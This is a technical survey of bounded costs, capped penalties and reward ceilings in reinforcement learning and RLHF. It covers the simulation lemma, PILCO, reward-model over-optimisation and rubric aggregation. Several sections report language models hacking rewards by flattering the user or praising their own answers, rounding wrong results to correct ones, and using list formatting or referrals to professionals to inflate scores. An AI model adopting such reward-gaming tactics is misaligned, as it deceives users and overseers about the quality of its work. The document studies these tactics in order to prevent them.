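The model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability, and this changes the average of V̂ by at most ε times its range, or εC/(1 − γ). What remains is the same kind of error one step later. If Δ is the largest error over all states, then Δ ≤ γεC/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and rearranging gives

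$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, C\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With C = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the model's estimate for a policy can be off by at most 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Theorists call this result the simulation lemma. The version in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) also allows for errors in the reward, which add at most the largest such error divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in each step's cost adds at most 0.1. Errors in the predicted state do far more damage because later predictions start from the wrong state.

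For example, a model might predict that a robot will stay in a safe, cost-free state forever, when the robot actually has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of falling into a pit where every step costs 1. The predicted total is 0 and the true total is 9.0, which is the largest gap possible with these numbers. Lobel and Parr proved a tight limit on this gap in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), and showed that the standard formula is the limit's best linear approximation when the model's errors are small. The formula is much looser for larger errors. If the chance of falling is 1 in 100 (ε = 0.01), the formula gives 99, but the true total is only 49.7. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness result as a reason to look for improvements in how developers train the model, since better analysis of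 the gap would add little.

The model can underestimate the cost of the planner's chosen policy by up to Δ and overestimate the cost of the truly best policy by up to Δ. The chosen policy's true cost can therefore exceed the best policy's by up to 2Δ, or 19.8 in the example. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) calls this difference the robustness error. The 2Δ limit holds however hard the planner searches, because ε bounds the model's error at every state and action.

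That is a demanding assumption for a learned model. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that depends only on the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the model, with a constant twice as large. But a planner chooses which states to visit, so it can raise that average by moving to states where the error is higher.

### Costs without a ceiling

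The derivation fails if the cost has no upper limit, because misplaced probability can then change the average by any amount. Suppose a robot will reach its target, but its model predicts a 1% chance that it ends up 100 units away. This adds 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the expected cost if the cost is the squared distance, but at most 0.01 if the cost saturates at 1. If the predicted distance is 1,000 units instead, the error in the quadratic cost grows to 10,000, while the error in the saturating cost is still at most 0.01. The total variation distance is 0.01 at either distance, so no formula based on ε alone can limit the error in a quadratic cost.

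One remedy is to measure both how much probability the model misplaces and how far. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. It is 0.01 × 100 = 1 in the first example. A cost is Lipschitz with constant L if moving by one unit changes it by at most L. If a model has Wasserstein error w, its estimate of the next state's expected cost is then off by at most L·w. Plain distance is Lipschitz with L = 1, but squared distance isn't Lipschitz for any L, because it gets steeper without limit as the distance grows.

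Planning over many steps also requires a condition on the dynamics. Suppose that taking the same action from two states a distance d apart leads to distributions at most αd apart. If γα is below 1, the argument used for total variation shows that the model misjudges the lowest achievable total cost by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, L\, w}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\alpha)}$$

With L = 1, w = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and α = 1, this is again 9.9. If small displacements grow by 2% per step, γα exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. A pole balanced upright behaves this way, because it drifts further from vertical until a controller corrects it.

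Zhou and colleagues prefer Wasserstein distance partly because models learned from data may never become accurate in total variation. For example, a developer might model the random disturbances acting on a machine by replaying ones recorded in a log. If the true disturbances vary continuously, each logged value has probability zero under the true distribution. The total variation distance then stays at its maximum of 1 however long the log is, while the Wasserstein distance shrinks as the log grows. Zhou and colleagues still assume a bounded cost throughout, so their Lipschitz conditions supplement the bound.

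Earlier work asked the simpler question of whether a policy designed for a slightly wrong model becomes optimal as the model improves. Zhou and colleagues credit Kara and Yüksel's *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control* (2018) with showing that it does for discounted costs, and *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* (2020) with showing the same for long-run average costs. Both rely on a form of weak convergence, which requires the model's averages to approach the true ones for every bounded continuous function. To see why the bound matters, suppose the nth model in a series gives probability 1/n to a state n units away from the true one. These models converge weakly to the truth, and the error in the average of any bounded continuous cost shrinks to zero. But if the cost is squared distance from the true state,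 the error is n²/n = n, which grows without limit.

### Agents that consider every computable world

Unbounded utilities cause a more basic problem for idealised agents such as AIXI, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) showed that such an agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies if its utility function is computable, unbounded and depends only on what it perceives.

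Utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink. An environment that takes n bits to describe gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, but the largest output of an n-bit program grows faster than any computable function of n. Even much slower growth would make the expected utility diverge. If hypothesis n had probability 2⁻ⁿ and utility 4ⁿ, for example, it would contribute 2ⁿ to the sum. De Blanc had already proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that, with priors of this kind, a computable utility function has a convergent expected utility if and only if it is bounded.

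de Blanc lists other ways out, such as considering fewer environments or using an uncomputable utility function, but suggests that a bounded utility may be the simplest. It doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. Suppose an agent earns 1 − 1/t for pressing a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses it. Its utility never exceeds 1, but waiting one more step is always better. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar case of endless delay to explain why its version of AIXI requires a continuous utility function.

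Real systems can only approximate such an agent. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies a learned model that predicts well on data collected by one policy and then guides a different policy. Let η be the model's KL divergence from the ideal predictor over whole training episodes, measured in bits. Choose a coverage limit c, and let δ be the probability that the new policy enters a branch that it reaches more than c times as often as the data-collecting policy did. If returns lie between 0 and 1, then

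$$\text{value error} \;\le\; \delta + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\, c\, \eta}$$

The square-root term limits the error where the training data gives adequate coverage. On the other branches the model could be completely wrong, but each visit adds an error of at most 1 because the return is bounded. With η = 0.0001, c = 100 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.11. Suwandi proves that neither term can be dropped. The result is useful because it holds even when some branches are entirely missing from the data. It is uninformative about a planner that goes straight to such a branch, since δ is then 1. Accurate predictions about the chosen policy also don't ensure that the model's predictions about the alternatives are accurate.

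### PILCO's saturating cost

*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes PILCO, a robot-learning method that combines a saturating cost with a model that estimates its own uncertainty. PILCO is designed to learn from very few trials, when a model that makes a single confident prediction can be badly wrong. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance for each predicted change of state. It carries this uncertainty forward through time, averages the cost over the predicted states and adjusts the policy to lower that average. It then runs the policy on the real system, adds the new data to the model and repeats.

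The cost depends only on the distance d from the target state:

$$c(x) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

Close to the target, the cost is roughly d²/(2σ_c²), like the quadratic costs of classical control. More than a few widths σ_c away, it is almost exactly 1. Deisenroth and colleagues argue that a quadratic cost gives too much weight to the worst deviation along a predicted trajectory, which makes policy updates less useful early in learning, when predictions are very uncertain.

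With one dimension, a target at 0 and a predicted position that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, their formula for the expected cost becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[c] = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/\sigma_c^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma_c^2+s^2)}\right)$$

The table compares confident and uncertain predictions for σ_c = 1.

| Predicted position | Expected squared distance | Expected saturating cost |
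|---|---|---|
| Mean 5, standard deviation 0.1 | 25.01 | 0.999996 |
| Mean 5, standard deviation 3 | 34 | 0.909 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 9 | 0.684 |

Uncertainty always increases the expected squared distance, but it lowers the expected saturating cost when the mean is far from the target. A confident prediction of missing by 5 already has nearly the maximum cost, so a wider spread can add little to it and may include states near the target. When the mean is on the target, a wider spread can only raise the expected cost. A little more uncertainty lowers the expected cost when μ² > σ_c² + s² and raises it when μ² is below that threshold.

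PILCO therefore explores uncertain regions when its model predicts failure and follows predictable trajectories when its model predicts success, without a separate exploration bonus. Data from the uncertain regions also makes the model more accurate there. Learning needs the uncertainty too, because a model that predicted failure with little uncertainty would give almost no indication of how to improve the policy. In the example with a mean of 5, moving the mean slightly closer to the target lowers the expected cost about 2,000 times as much with a standard deviation of 3 as with 0.1.

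This preference for uncertain states is reasonable if failure only means that a pendulum swings the wrong way. It is dangerous if the uncertain region might contain outcomes much worse than missing the target, because their cost is still capped at 1.

### A capped penalty is a price

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each object it breaks, up to a maximum of 5 points per trip. After the fifth breakage, further damage carries no penalty. If a delivery earns 6 points and the only available route would destroy everything in the room, the robot still gains a point by taking it. With the cap, a large enough reward outweighs the penalty for any amount of damage.

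A capped penalty deters violations even less when the violation is uncertain. A plan with a 10% chance of the maximum penalty has an expected penalty of only 0.5, so a reward slightly above 0.5 is enough to justify it.

Limiting the *reward* helps here. Suppose that the task reward lies between 0 and R, that a violation forfeits the reward and incurs a penalty n, and that at least one policy never violates the rule. The best policy must score at least 0, because the compliant policy does. If it violates the rule with probability p, its score is at most R(1 − p) − np, and therefore

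$$p \;\le\; \frac{R}{R+n}$$

With R = 1, violations can occur up to 50% of the time under a penalty of 1, up to 4.8% under a penalty of 20 and up to 0.1% under a penalty of 1,000. If the reward has no limit, no finite penalty guarantees a limit on how often violations occur.

Designers could respond by making the penalty very large, but this brings back the sensitivity to model error that the bounded cost removed. With a penalty of 20 per step instead of a maximum cost of 1, the limit of 9.9 in the first example becomes 198, nearly twice everything at stake in the original task. False alarms also have a larger effect. If a model wrongly predicts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation, a penalty of 20 subtracts 0.02 from the plan's score, whereas a penalty of 10,000 subtracts 10, so the planner would give up a reward of 1 to avoid a danger that doesn't exist.

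A hard constraint removes forbidden options instead of penalising them. This is easy for actions, which the designer controls. PILCO, for instance, passes its motor commands through a function whose output can't exceed the motor's limit, so no cost or reward can produce a stronger command. Outcomes are harder to constrain because the planner has to predict them. If the model gives every action some tiny chance of a violation, a rule that allows no chance of violation forbids every action. Designers can instead allow a small violation rate, but they then need a way to keep the policy within that rate.

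Lagrange multipliers do this with an adjustable penalty. The designer chooses a permitted violation rate, and training raises the penalty per violation while the policy exceeds that rate and lowers it when the policy falls below. If the process settles at a positive penalty, the violation rate equals the permitted rate. The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but this method controls only how often violations occur, so a rare violation could still be severe.

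#### Penalties for overspending

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues compared many of these designs directly in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026). They trained language-model agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a text-based grid world. Each agent had a budget of steps, tokens or calls to the apps, and the prompt showed how much remained. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, before any penalty for exceeding the budget.

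The next table shows the reward for a successful but over-budget attempt under six of the designs. For designs with a learned price, this is the reward once the price has reached its cap. The last column shows each design's average shortfall from the best method at each budget, in percentage points of tasks completed within budget.

| Treatment of overspending | 10% over | Twice the budget | Ten times | Shortfall |
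|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty, capped at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 14.01 |
| Learned flat price, capped at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.46 |
| Fixed reward of −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Sigmoid penalty, approaching 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 3.82 |
| Reward set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Learned price plus linear penalty, each capped at 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 2.92 |

The linear penalty is the clearest example of a penalty that an agent can accept in exchange for finishing the task. An agent that finishes earns at least 0.5 however much it overspends, while an agent that stays within budget and fails earns 0. Lamb and colleagues ranked ten designs, and this one had the largest shortfall. The level of the cap doesn't explain the whole ranking, though, because the learned flat penalty can also remove the entire reward and still did worse than setting the reward to 0. The fixed reward of −1 generally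 produced the best compliance, but its agents completed fewer tasks within budget, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit.

Flat and capped penalties can also fail to discourage overspending when it is worst. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task with the same budget, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight overspend, a flat penalty of any size lowers every score equally and has no effect. A capped linear penalty still favours smaller overruns, unless all eight attempts have passed the cap. However, agents trained with a reward of 0 or −1 for overspending had comparatively small overruns, even though neither design penalises a large overrun more than a small one.

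Lamb and colleagues capped the learned penalties so that an over-budget success would never score below a within-budget failure. They acknowledge that this removes the guarantee, since the penalty can reach its cap while the agent is still going over budget too often. Most of their comparisons used only one training run per method, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

#### Penalties for the worst step

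Averaging over steps also allows violations, because good behaviour at some steps can offset bad behaviour at others. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Weakest Link*, using small language models that learn mathematical reasoning from a larger teacher model. A student rewarded only for correct final answers can learn tricks, such as rounding a wrong result to the right one. The usual remedy adds a penalty for text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but a student can offset one invalid step with many predictable words.

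Their proof that a soft penalty can't always prevent this uses two answers of two steps each. The sound answer gets a reward of 1, and its steps have costs of 1 and 1. The flawed answer gets a slightly higher reward, and its steps have costs of 2 and 0. Both have a total cost of 2, so the flawed answer scores higher however strong the penalty is. Zimmer and colleagues instead require the average cost to stay within a threshold at every point in the answer. With a threshold of 1, the flawed answer fails at its first step.

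The rule is much stricter early in an answer than late in it. For example, a threshold might require the teacher to give the words so far a geometric average probability of at least one quarter. If the student's earlier text was perfectly predictable, the tenth token could then have a probability as low as about one in a million, and by the 500th token the student could include a step that the teacher considers practically impossible. Predictable text can offset an improbable step that comes later, but it can't make up for a step that has already broken the rule.

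A violation ends the student's chance of a reward and brings a penalty of n. Zimmer and colleagues prove that the best policy satisfies the constraint with certainty as n grows without limit, provided that some policy can satisfy it. In the experiments n was 20 and the maximum reward was 1, so by the earlier inequality the best policy could violate the constraint up to 4.8% of the time. Compliance during training was close to 100%.

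Compliance was lower on new problems. The table shows results on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems. Here, compliance means an average probability of at least one half throughout the answer. A separate language model judged whether the reasoning was valid.

| Training method | Correct answers | Compliance | Correct with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 76.2% | 1.0% | 64.4% |
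| Soft penalty, strength 0.001 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| Soft penalty, strength 0.1 | 66.7% | 84.3% | 58.7% |
| Constraint at one quarter | 76.1% | 83.9% | 65.8% |
| Constraint at one half | 73.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% |

The constraint at one quarter matched the accuracy of training on the task reward alone and greatly increased compliance. None of the soft penalties did both. Its advantage in valid reasoning was much smaller, at 1.5 percentage points. The student trained on the same threshold used in the test broke it in about 40% of its answers. The severe penalty during training had removed the incentive to break the threshold on the training problems, but it did not prevent violations elsewhere. Lamb and colleagues likewise conclude that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff that stops the agent when it reaches the limit.

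## Ceilings and thresholds on a reward-model score

The main difficulty with a hard cap, min(r, c), is choosing the ceiling c. If c is too high, the policy starts to over-optimise before reaching it, and if c is too low, training stops rewarding real improvements.

### What happens above the cap

Responses that reach the cap all get the same reward, so something else determines which ones the policy favours. A KL penalty keeps them in their original proportions, but a second reward term can become the only thing the policy optimises. Suppose a developer adds a small bonus for brevity to min(r, 5). Once every response scores at least 5, only brevity can raise the reward, and the policy will keep shortening its answers until they are about to fall below the cap or the KL penalty stops it. With neither a penalty nor a second term, the policy drifts with the random noise in its updates. A cap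 deliberately adds to the ties that any proxy already has. Wang and colleagues point out that any proxy gives the same score to many different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one.

With a KL penalty, the cap also limits how far the best policy can move from the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference policy reaches the cap with probability p. Sampling from it and keeping only the responses that reach the cap would give the maximum reward, c, at a KL divergence of log(1/p). A larger divergence would increase the penalty without raising the reward above c, so the best policy's divergence can't exceed log(1/p). The formula for the best policy also implies that no response can become more than 1/p times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If one response in 100 reaches the cap, a one-in-a-million exploit can't become more common than one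 in 10,000.

A developer could therefore set c at a chosen percentile of the reference policy's scores. However, a cap limits how much the policy can improve. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without a cap, the best policy's average score is 1/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks. With a cap at 2, which about one response in 44 reaches, the average raw score never exceeds 2.37. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports PPO runs in which lowering the ceiling helped in much the same way as raising β. A single cap also may not suit every prompt, since a score of 2 might be routine for one and out of reach for another.

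A percentile says nothing about where the true reward starts to fall. To find that point, a developer needs some other measure of quality.

### Proxy points

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for that point in rewards built from several components. They call it the proxy point, the value of a component beyond which raising it further reduces evaluated quality. They argue that stopping training early is a poor solution for such rewards because each component may reach its proxy point at a different time.

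Their task was to predict the next line of a conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, on 35,000 examples with two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the generated line matches the real one in words and phrasing. The intent reward is 1 if a trained classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as a question or an instruction, and 0 otherwise.

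The evaluation score averaged six automatic measures. Three measured word overlap with the real line, and three measured the variety and length of the output. Moskovitz and colleagues chose them so that over-optimising either reward would lower the score, not to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether thresholds work when over-optimisation occurs, but not how often it occurs or whether people would have preferred the results.

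To find the proxy points, they trained policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty, with five runs per reward. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell.

#### Why correlated rewards shift the thresholds

Training on one reward also changes the other, so a peak found this way partly depends on how the other reward changed. For example, suppose that quality is −(a − 1)² − (b − 1)², which is highest when rewards a and b both equal 1. If training on a leaves b unchanged, quality peaks at a = 1. If both rewards start at zero and b rises half as much as a, the peak moves to a = 1.2. If b falls half as much as a rises, the peak moves to a = 0.4. A developer who measured 1.2 for each reward separately and used both numbers as thresholds would overshoot the best point.

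Moskovitz and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a degree-10 polynomial surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards. They ignored regions with little data and took the highest point of what remained, which gave thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Training with these joint thresholds worked better than with the two separate peaks.

#### Holding each reward at its threshold

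The next step was to train a policy that reaches each threshold without going past it. In the version that worked best, the policy stays as close as it can to the reference policy while each average reward v_i equals its threshold θ_i:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

The weights μ_i are Lagrange multipliers, which training adjusts like the penalties that enforce a permitted violation rate. Here a weight can also become negative. If the average intent reward stays above 0.48 for long enough, the policy starts to earn more for failing to match the intent. Moskovitz and colleagues also had to bound the weights to keep training stable, so they passed each one through a function with limits of −1 and 1. They checked the thresholds against the rewards the policy actually earned, because the critic's predictions were too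 inaccurate early in training.

They compared five methods, with five runs each.

| Method | Objective | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with a limit on KL divergence | Below the two best |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance of each reward from its threshold, with fixed weights | Below the two best |
| All-PPO | As PPO, but keep each reward at or below its threshold | Below the two best |
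| μ-PPO | Minimise KL divergence with each reward at or above its threshold | Second best |
| ξ-PPO | Minimise KL divergence with each reward equal to its threshold | Best by a small margin |

The method that most resembles a plain ceiling, All-PPO, kept both rewards below their thresholds but was not among the best. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute its weaker performance to unstable training. They think the two best methods succeeded by adjusting the policy and the weights together. None of the five methods replaced each reward with min(r, θ) and changed nothing else, so the comparison doesn't show how much a cap would achieve by itself.

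A second test changed only the thresholds. Lowering both by 10% made quality rise faster at first but level off lower. Raising both by 10% led to over-optimisation and also gave worse results. A developer therefore has to estimate the thresholds quite accurately. ξ-PPO was also more stable than ordinary PPO when training ran three times as long.

These constraints apply to average rewards, so they have the same weakness as a sigmoid applied to the average score. If the reward model is unbounded, a policy could meet the constraints through a few enormous scores. This matters little for METEOR and intent, which can't exceed 1.

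#### The cost of finding thresholds

Finding the thresholds took ten training runs, each of 8 to 10 hours on one A100 graphics processor. For a fair comparison, Moskovitz and colleagues also gave PPO and PPO-SAT ten runs each to choose their fixed weights. Their automatic score takes almost no compute, but in practice human raters would have to judge samples throughout every run, which would be a larger burden than the training.

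One variant searches for thresholds during a single training run. It starts with three pairs of thresholds close to the untrained model's own scores, trains the policy to reach each pair, and measures the evaluation score at each. It then repeatedly replaces the worst pair with a better one, a procedure known as the Nelder–Mead method. This gave strong results in 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ξ-PPO including the ten preliminary runs. In one example, however, the search settled on a local peak and missed the highest one. The range of achievable thresholds was also small, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good pair.

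All of these methods need some access to the true objective, or at least to a better measure of it than the reward. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the approach to a single learned reward model, and finds the proxy point by comparing the reward model's scores with those of a gold model, which developers don't have outside laboratory experiments.

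#### A ceiling on the suspect part of a reward

Another option is to limit only the part of the reward that the policy seems to be exploiting. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that has already gone through RLHF and train a new reward network to tell its responses from those of the original model. They then split the network's score into a sum of contributions from separate features. They treat a feature as suspect if its average contribution on known examples of reward hacking is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal.

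One of their four proposed repairs trains the model further to maximise the rest of the reward while keeping the suspect features' average contribution below a ceiling. They typically set the ceiling at 10 to 20% of the original average contribution and enforce it with an adjustable penalty. They report that all four repairs reduced hacking and kept the model's capabilities within 3% of the original. With the ceiling, the developer doesn't have to cap rewards for honest improvement. But this repair requires examples of the hack, and it doesn't affect exploits that use features nobody has flagged.

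### Diminishing returns in rubric scores

Many recent systems replace a single reward-model score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the results, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Suppose two equally weighted criteria are each scored from 1 to 5. A response that scores 5 and 1 ties with one that scores 3 and 3. If each score counts only up to 3, the totals are 4 and 6, so the balanced response gets the higher reward.

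Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, apply this idea under the name saturation-aware aggregation. Beyond a certain level, further gains on one criterion earn less and less reward, though they don't give a formula. They also use a veto, which cancels the whole reward if a response fails an essential check, and an adjustment that magnifies differences between high scores. This adjustment works against saturation, and they don't explain how they balanced the two.

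Huang, Zhuang and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples, drawing on a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics. Its average over seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following rose from 65.29 to 70.50, above the 68.08 of the much larger DeepSeek-V3. One instruction-following score fell by 1.85 points. They report no run without saturation, so none of these changes can be attributed to saturation in particular. They credit the veto with the clearest improvement against reward hacking. In early runs the policy had quickly learned to exploit individual criteria, so they added a check that gave a score of zero to any response using either of two common tricks, praising the user's question or praising its own answer. With this check, they could train for longer without sudden spikes in reward.

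The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter rule, in which the reward is the minimum of three pass-or-fail checks on format, length and novelty. A response must pass all three to earn any reward, and exceeding a standard earns nothing more.

Limiting the credit for each criterion isn't enough. A weighted sum of passes can never exceed the total of the weights, but training on one can still make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge that had not seen the rubric preferred the untrained model to the trained one. Shortening the answers by 42% did not help, and a larger KL penalty helped only once it had stopped the policy from learning. Changing how the criteria were combined worked better, though most of the loss remained. Grouping them into sets that a response had to satisfy as a whole, without changing their wording, recovered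 a third of the lost quality. Having the judge give one verdict on the whole list recovered nearly 40%.

### Good enough at inference time

A developer can also apply thresholds while a trained model generates text, without further training. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does this with a method called SITAlign. The idea comes from Herbert Simon's work on satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. SITAlign maximises one main reward, such as helpfulness, and only requires each secondary reward, such as harmlessness, to reach a set level.

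At each step, SITAlign takes ten candidate next tokens and uses sample continuations to estimate the final rewards each would lead to. It then raises the weight of any secondary reward that would otherwise fall below its threshold, and picks a token using the combined score and the model's original probabilities. A secondary reward already above its threshold gets no weight.

To choose the harmlessness threshold, the researchers generated responses with the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, sorted them into six equal ranges of reward-model score from −36 to 0, and used GPT-4 to judge which were harmless. GPT-4 rated over 90% of those scoring −12 or more as harmless, so the researchers set the threshold at −12. This takes much less compute than finding a proxy point because it requires no training runs. But it tests only ordinary responses, and optimisation may find responses that reach −12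 without being harmless.

With this threshold, GPT-4 rated SITAlign's responses at least as helpful as the baseline's more often than it did for MOD, a method that maximises a weighted combination of the rewards. The margin was 22.3%, and about 10% in a similar test with humour as the secondary reward. MOD scored higher on the secondary rewards, so SITAlign had traded some harmlessness for helpfulness. Raising the threshold improved harmlessness slightly before the effect levelled off, while helpfulness fell.

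That comparison varies only the threshold, so it is reasonable evidence that maximising a secondary reward can be wasteful. It provides no evidence on whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation, because SITAlign puts no ceiling on the main reward. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves that question to future work.

### Fixed and moving caps

Once most responses reach a fixed cap, the policy has little left to learn from, and if the developer retrains the reward model, the old cap may no longer be meaningful. One alternative is a cap that stays a set distance above the running mean of recent capped rewards. It adapts to the scale of the scores, always leaves room for improvement and prevents one unusually high score from dominating an update.

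However, such a cap rises with the policy's rewards, so it limits how fast they can increase but may not limit the total increase. If the cap is 2 points above the running mean and each update moves that mean 1% of the way towards the latest rewards, the cap rises by up to 0.02 points per update, which is up to 20 points after 1,000 updates and 200 after 10,000.

The table shows how much this matters in the earlier example with normally distributed scores. It gives the average raw score of the best policy under a KL penalty, assuming training continues until the moving cap stops changing.

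| Cap | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| Fixed at 2 | 2.00 | 2.26 |
| 2 above the running mean | 3.96 | 9.95 |

The moving cap starts at 2, like the fixed one, but ends up allowing almost as much optimisation as no cap. If we add a one-in-a-million exploit with a raw score of 10,000 and keep β at 0.25, the exploit's share rises to only 22 in a million under the fixed cap, but to nearly 90% under the moving cap by the time that cap reaches 5.96. Since the exploit always scores at the cap, the mean then keeps rising and the cap rises with it. This is an inference from a simple model, not an experimental result, and a real run might end long before the drift became serious.

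The Nelder–Mead search also changes its thresholds during training, but it accepts new ones based on the separate evaluation score, not the proxy reward. *AMARIS* (2026), a system that rewrites rubrics during training, keeps the ceiling fixed and changes what earns the points. Under its instructions, the total reward is limited to 5, and persistently high scores are a reason to revise criteria outside a core set that never changes. The policy can then keep learning under the same numerical limit, but the protection against over-optimisation depends on whether the new criteria are harder to exploit than the old ones.

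## Sigmoid rewards and preference probabilities

The probability that one response beats another is easier to interpret than a raw score, so several methods reward a policy for the probability that its response beats a reference response, or for some function of that probability. This reward has a maximum because a probability can't exceed 1, and the developer chooses a reference response instead of a score.

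### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a reward of this kind from the goal of producing good responses. Let p(y) be the probability that people would call response y good. A developer who sampled from the reference policy and kept only the good responses would get y with probability proportional to π_ref(y)·p(y). Raising p(y) to the power 1/β makes this selection stricter or more lenient. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward u is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(u(y)/β), so it matches the adjusted selection when u(y) = log p(y).

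They then define a good response as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference response. If that reference scores r_ref, the Bradley–Terry model gives p(y) = σ(r(y) − r_ref), and the reward becomes

$$u(y) = \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

This is the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transformation. Its upper limit is 0, the logarithm of 1, but it has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. A response 50 points below the reference gets a reward of almost exactly −50.

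Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With β = 1, optimising a policy on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, although people would see little difference between them and the reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably. With the LSC reward, the factor is 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion for raw scores and 1.09 for LSC. The transformation has much less effect on poor responses. With β = 1, going from a 1% to a 10% chance of beating the reference multiplies the relative probability by 11 with raw scores and by 10 with LSC.

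#### Why the sum acts like "and"

Developers often want responses that are both helpful and harmless, and train a reward model for each property. Adding two LSC rewards gives the logarithm of the product of two probabilities. If the two judgements of a given response are independent, that product is the probability that the response is good in both respects.

For example, one response might have a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while another has a 45% chance on one property and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on the sum favours neither. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so LSC favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1.

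Adding the logarithms of the probabilities ranks responses by the product of their probabilities. A response with chances of 98% and 5% of satisfying two properties has a product of 0.05, below the 0.25 for a response with 50% on both. Adding the probabilities themselves would rank the first response slightly higher, at 1.03 against 1.00. That sum is the expected number of properties a response satisfies, so a near-certain success on one can still offset a near-certain failure on the other.

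Independence is a strong assumption. If the two reward models measure almost the same thing, a response with a 50% chance of satisfying each has nearly a 50% chance of satisfying both, but the formula gives 25%.

#### Choosing the opponent

The reference score determines where the reward starts to flatten, so choosing it involves the same trade-off as setting a hard cap. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. They drew 64 responses per prompt, then trained two small predictors to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the scores, assuming a normal distribution. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

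They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, using reward models with 220 million parameters. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and with a medium-sized PaLM 2 instructed to pick the better response. At every KL divergence, both evaluators rated the policy trained on the LSC reward above the one trained on raw scores. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence is important because any transformation that shrinks the reward also makes the policy move less.

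The policies trained on LSC rewards had fewer very low and very high scores. They also relied less on two known shortcuts: formatting answers as lists to appear helpful, and advising users to see a doctor, psychologist or lawyer to appear harmless.

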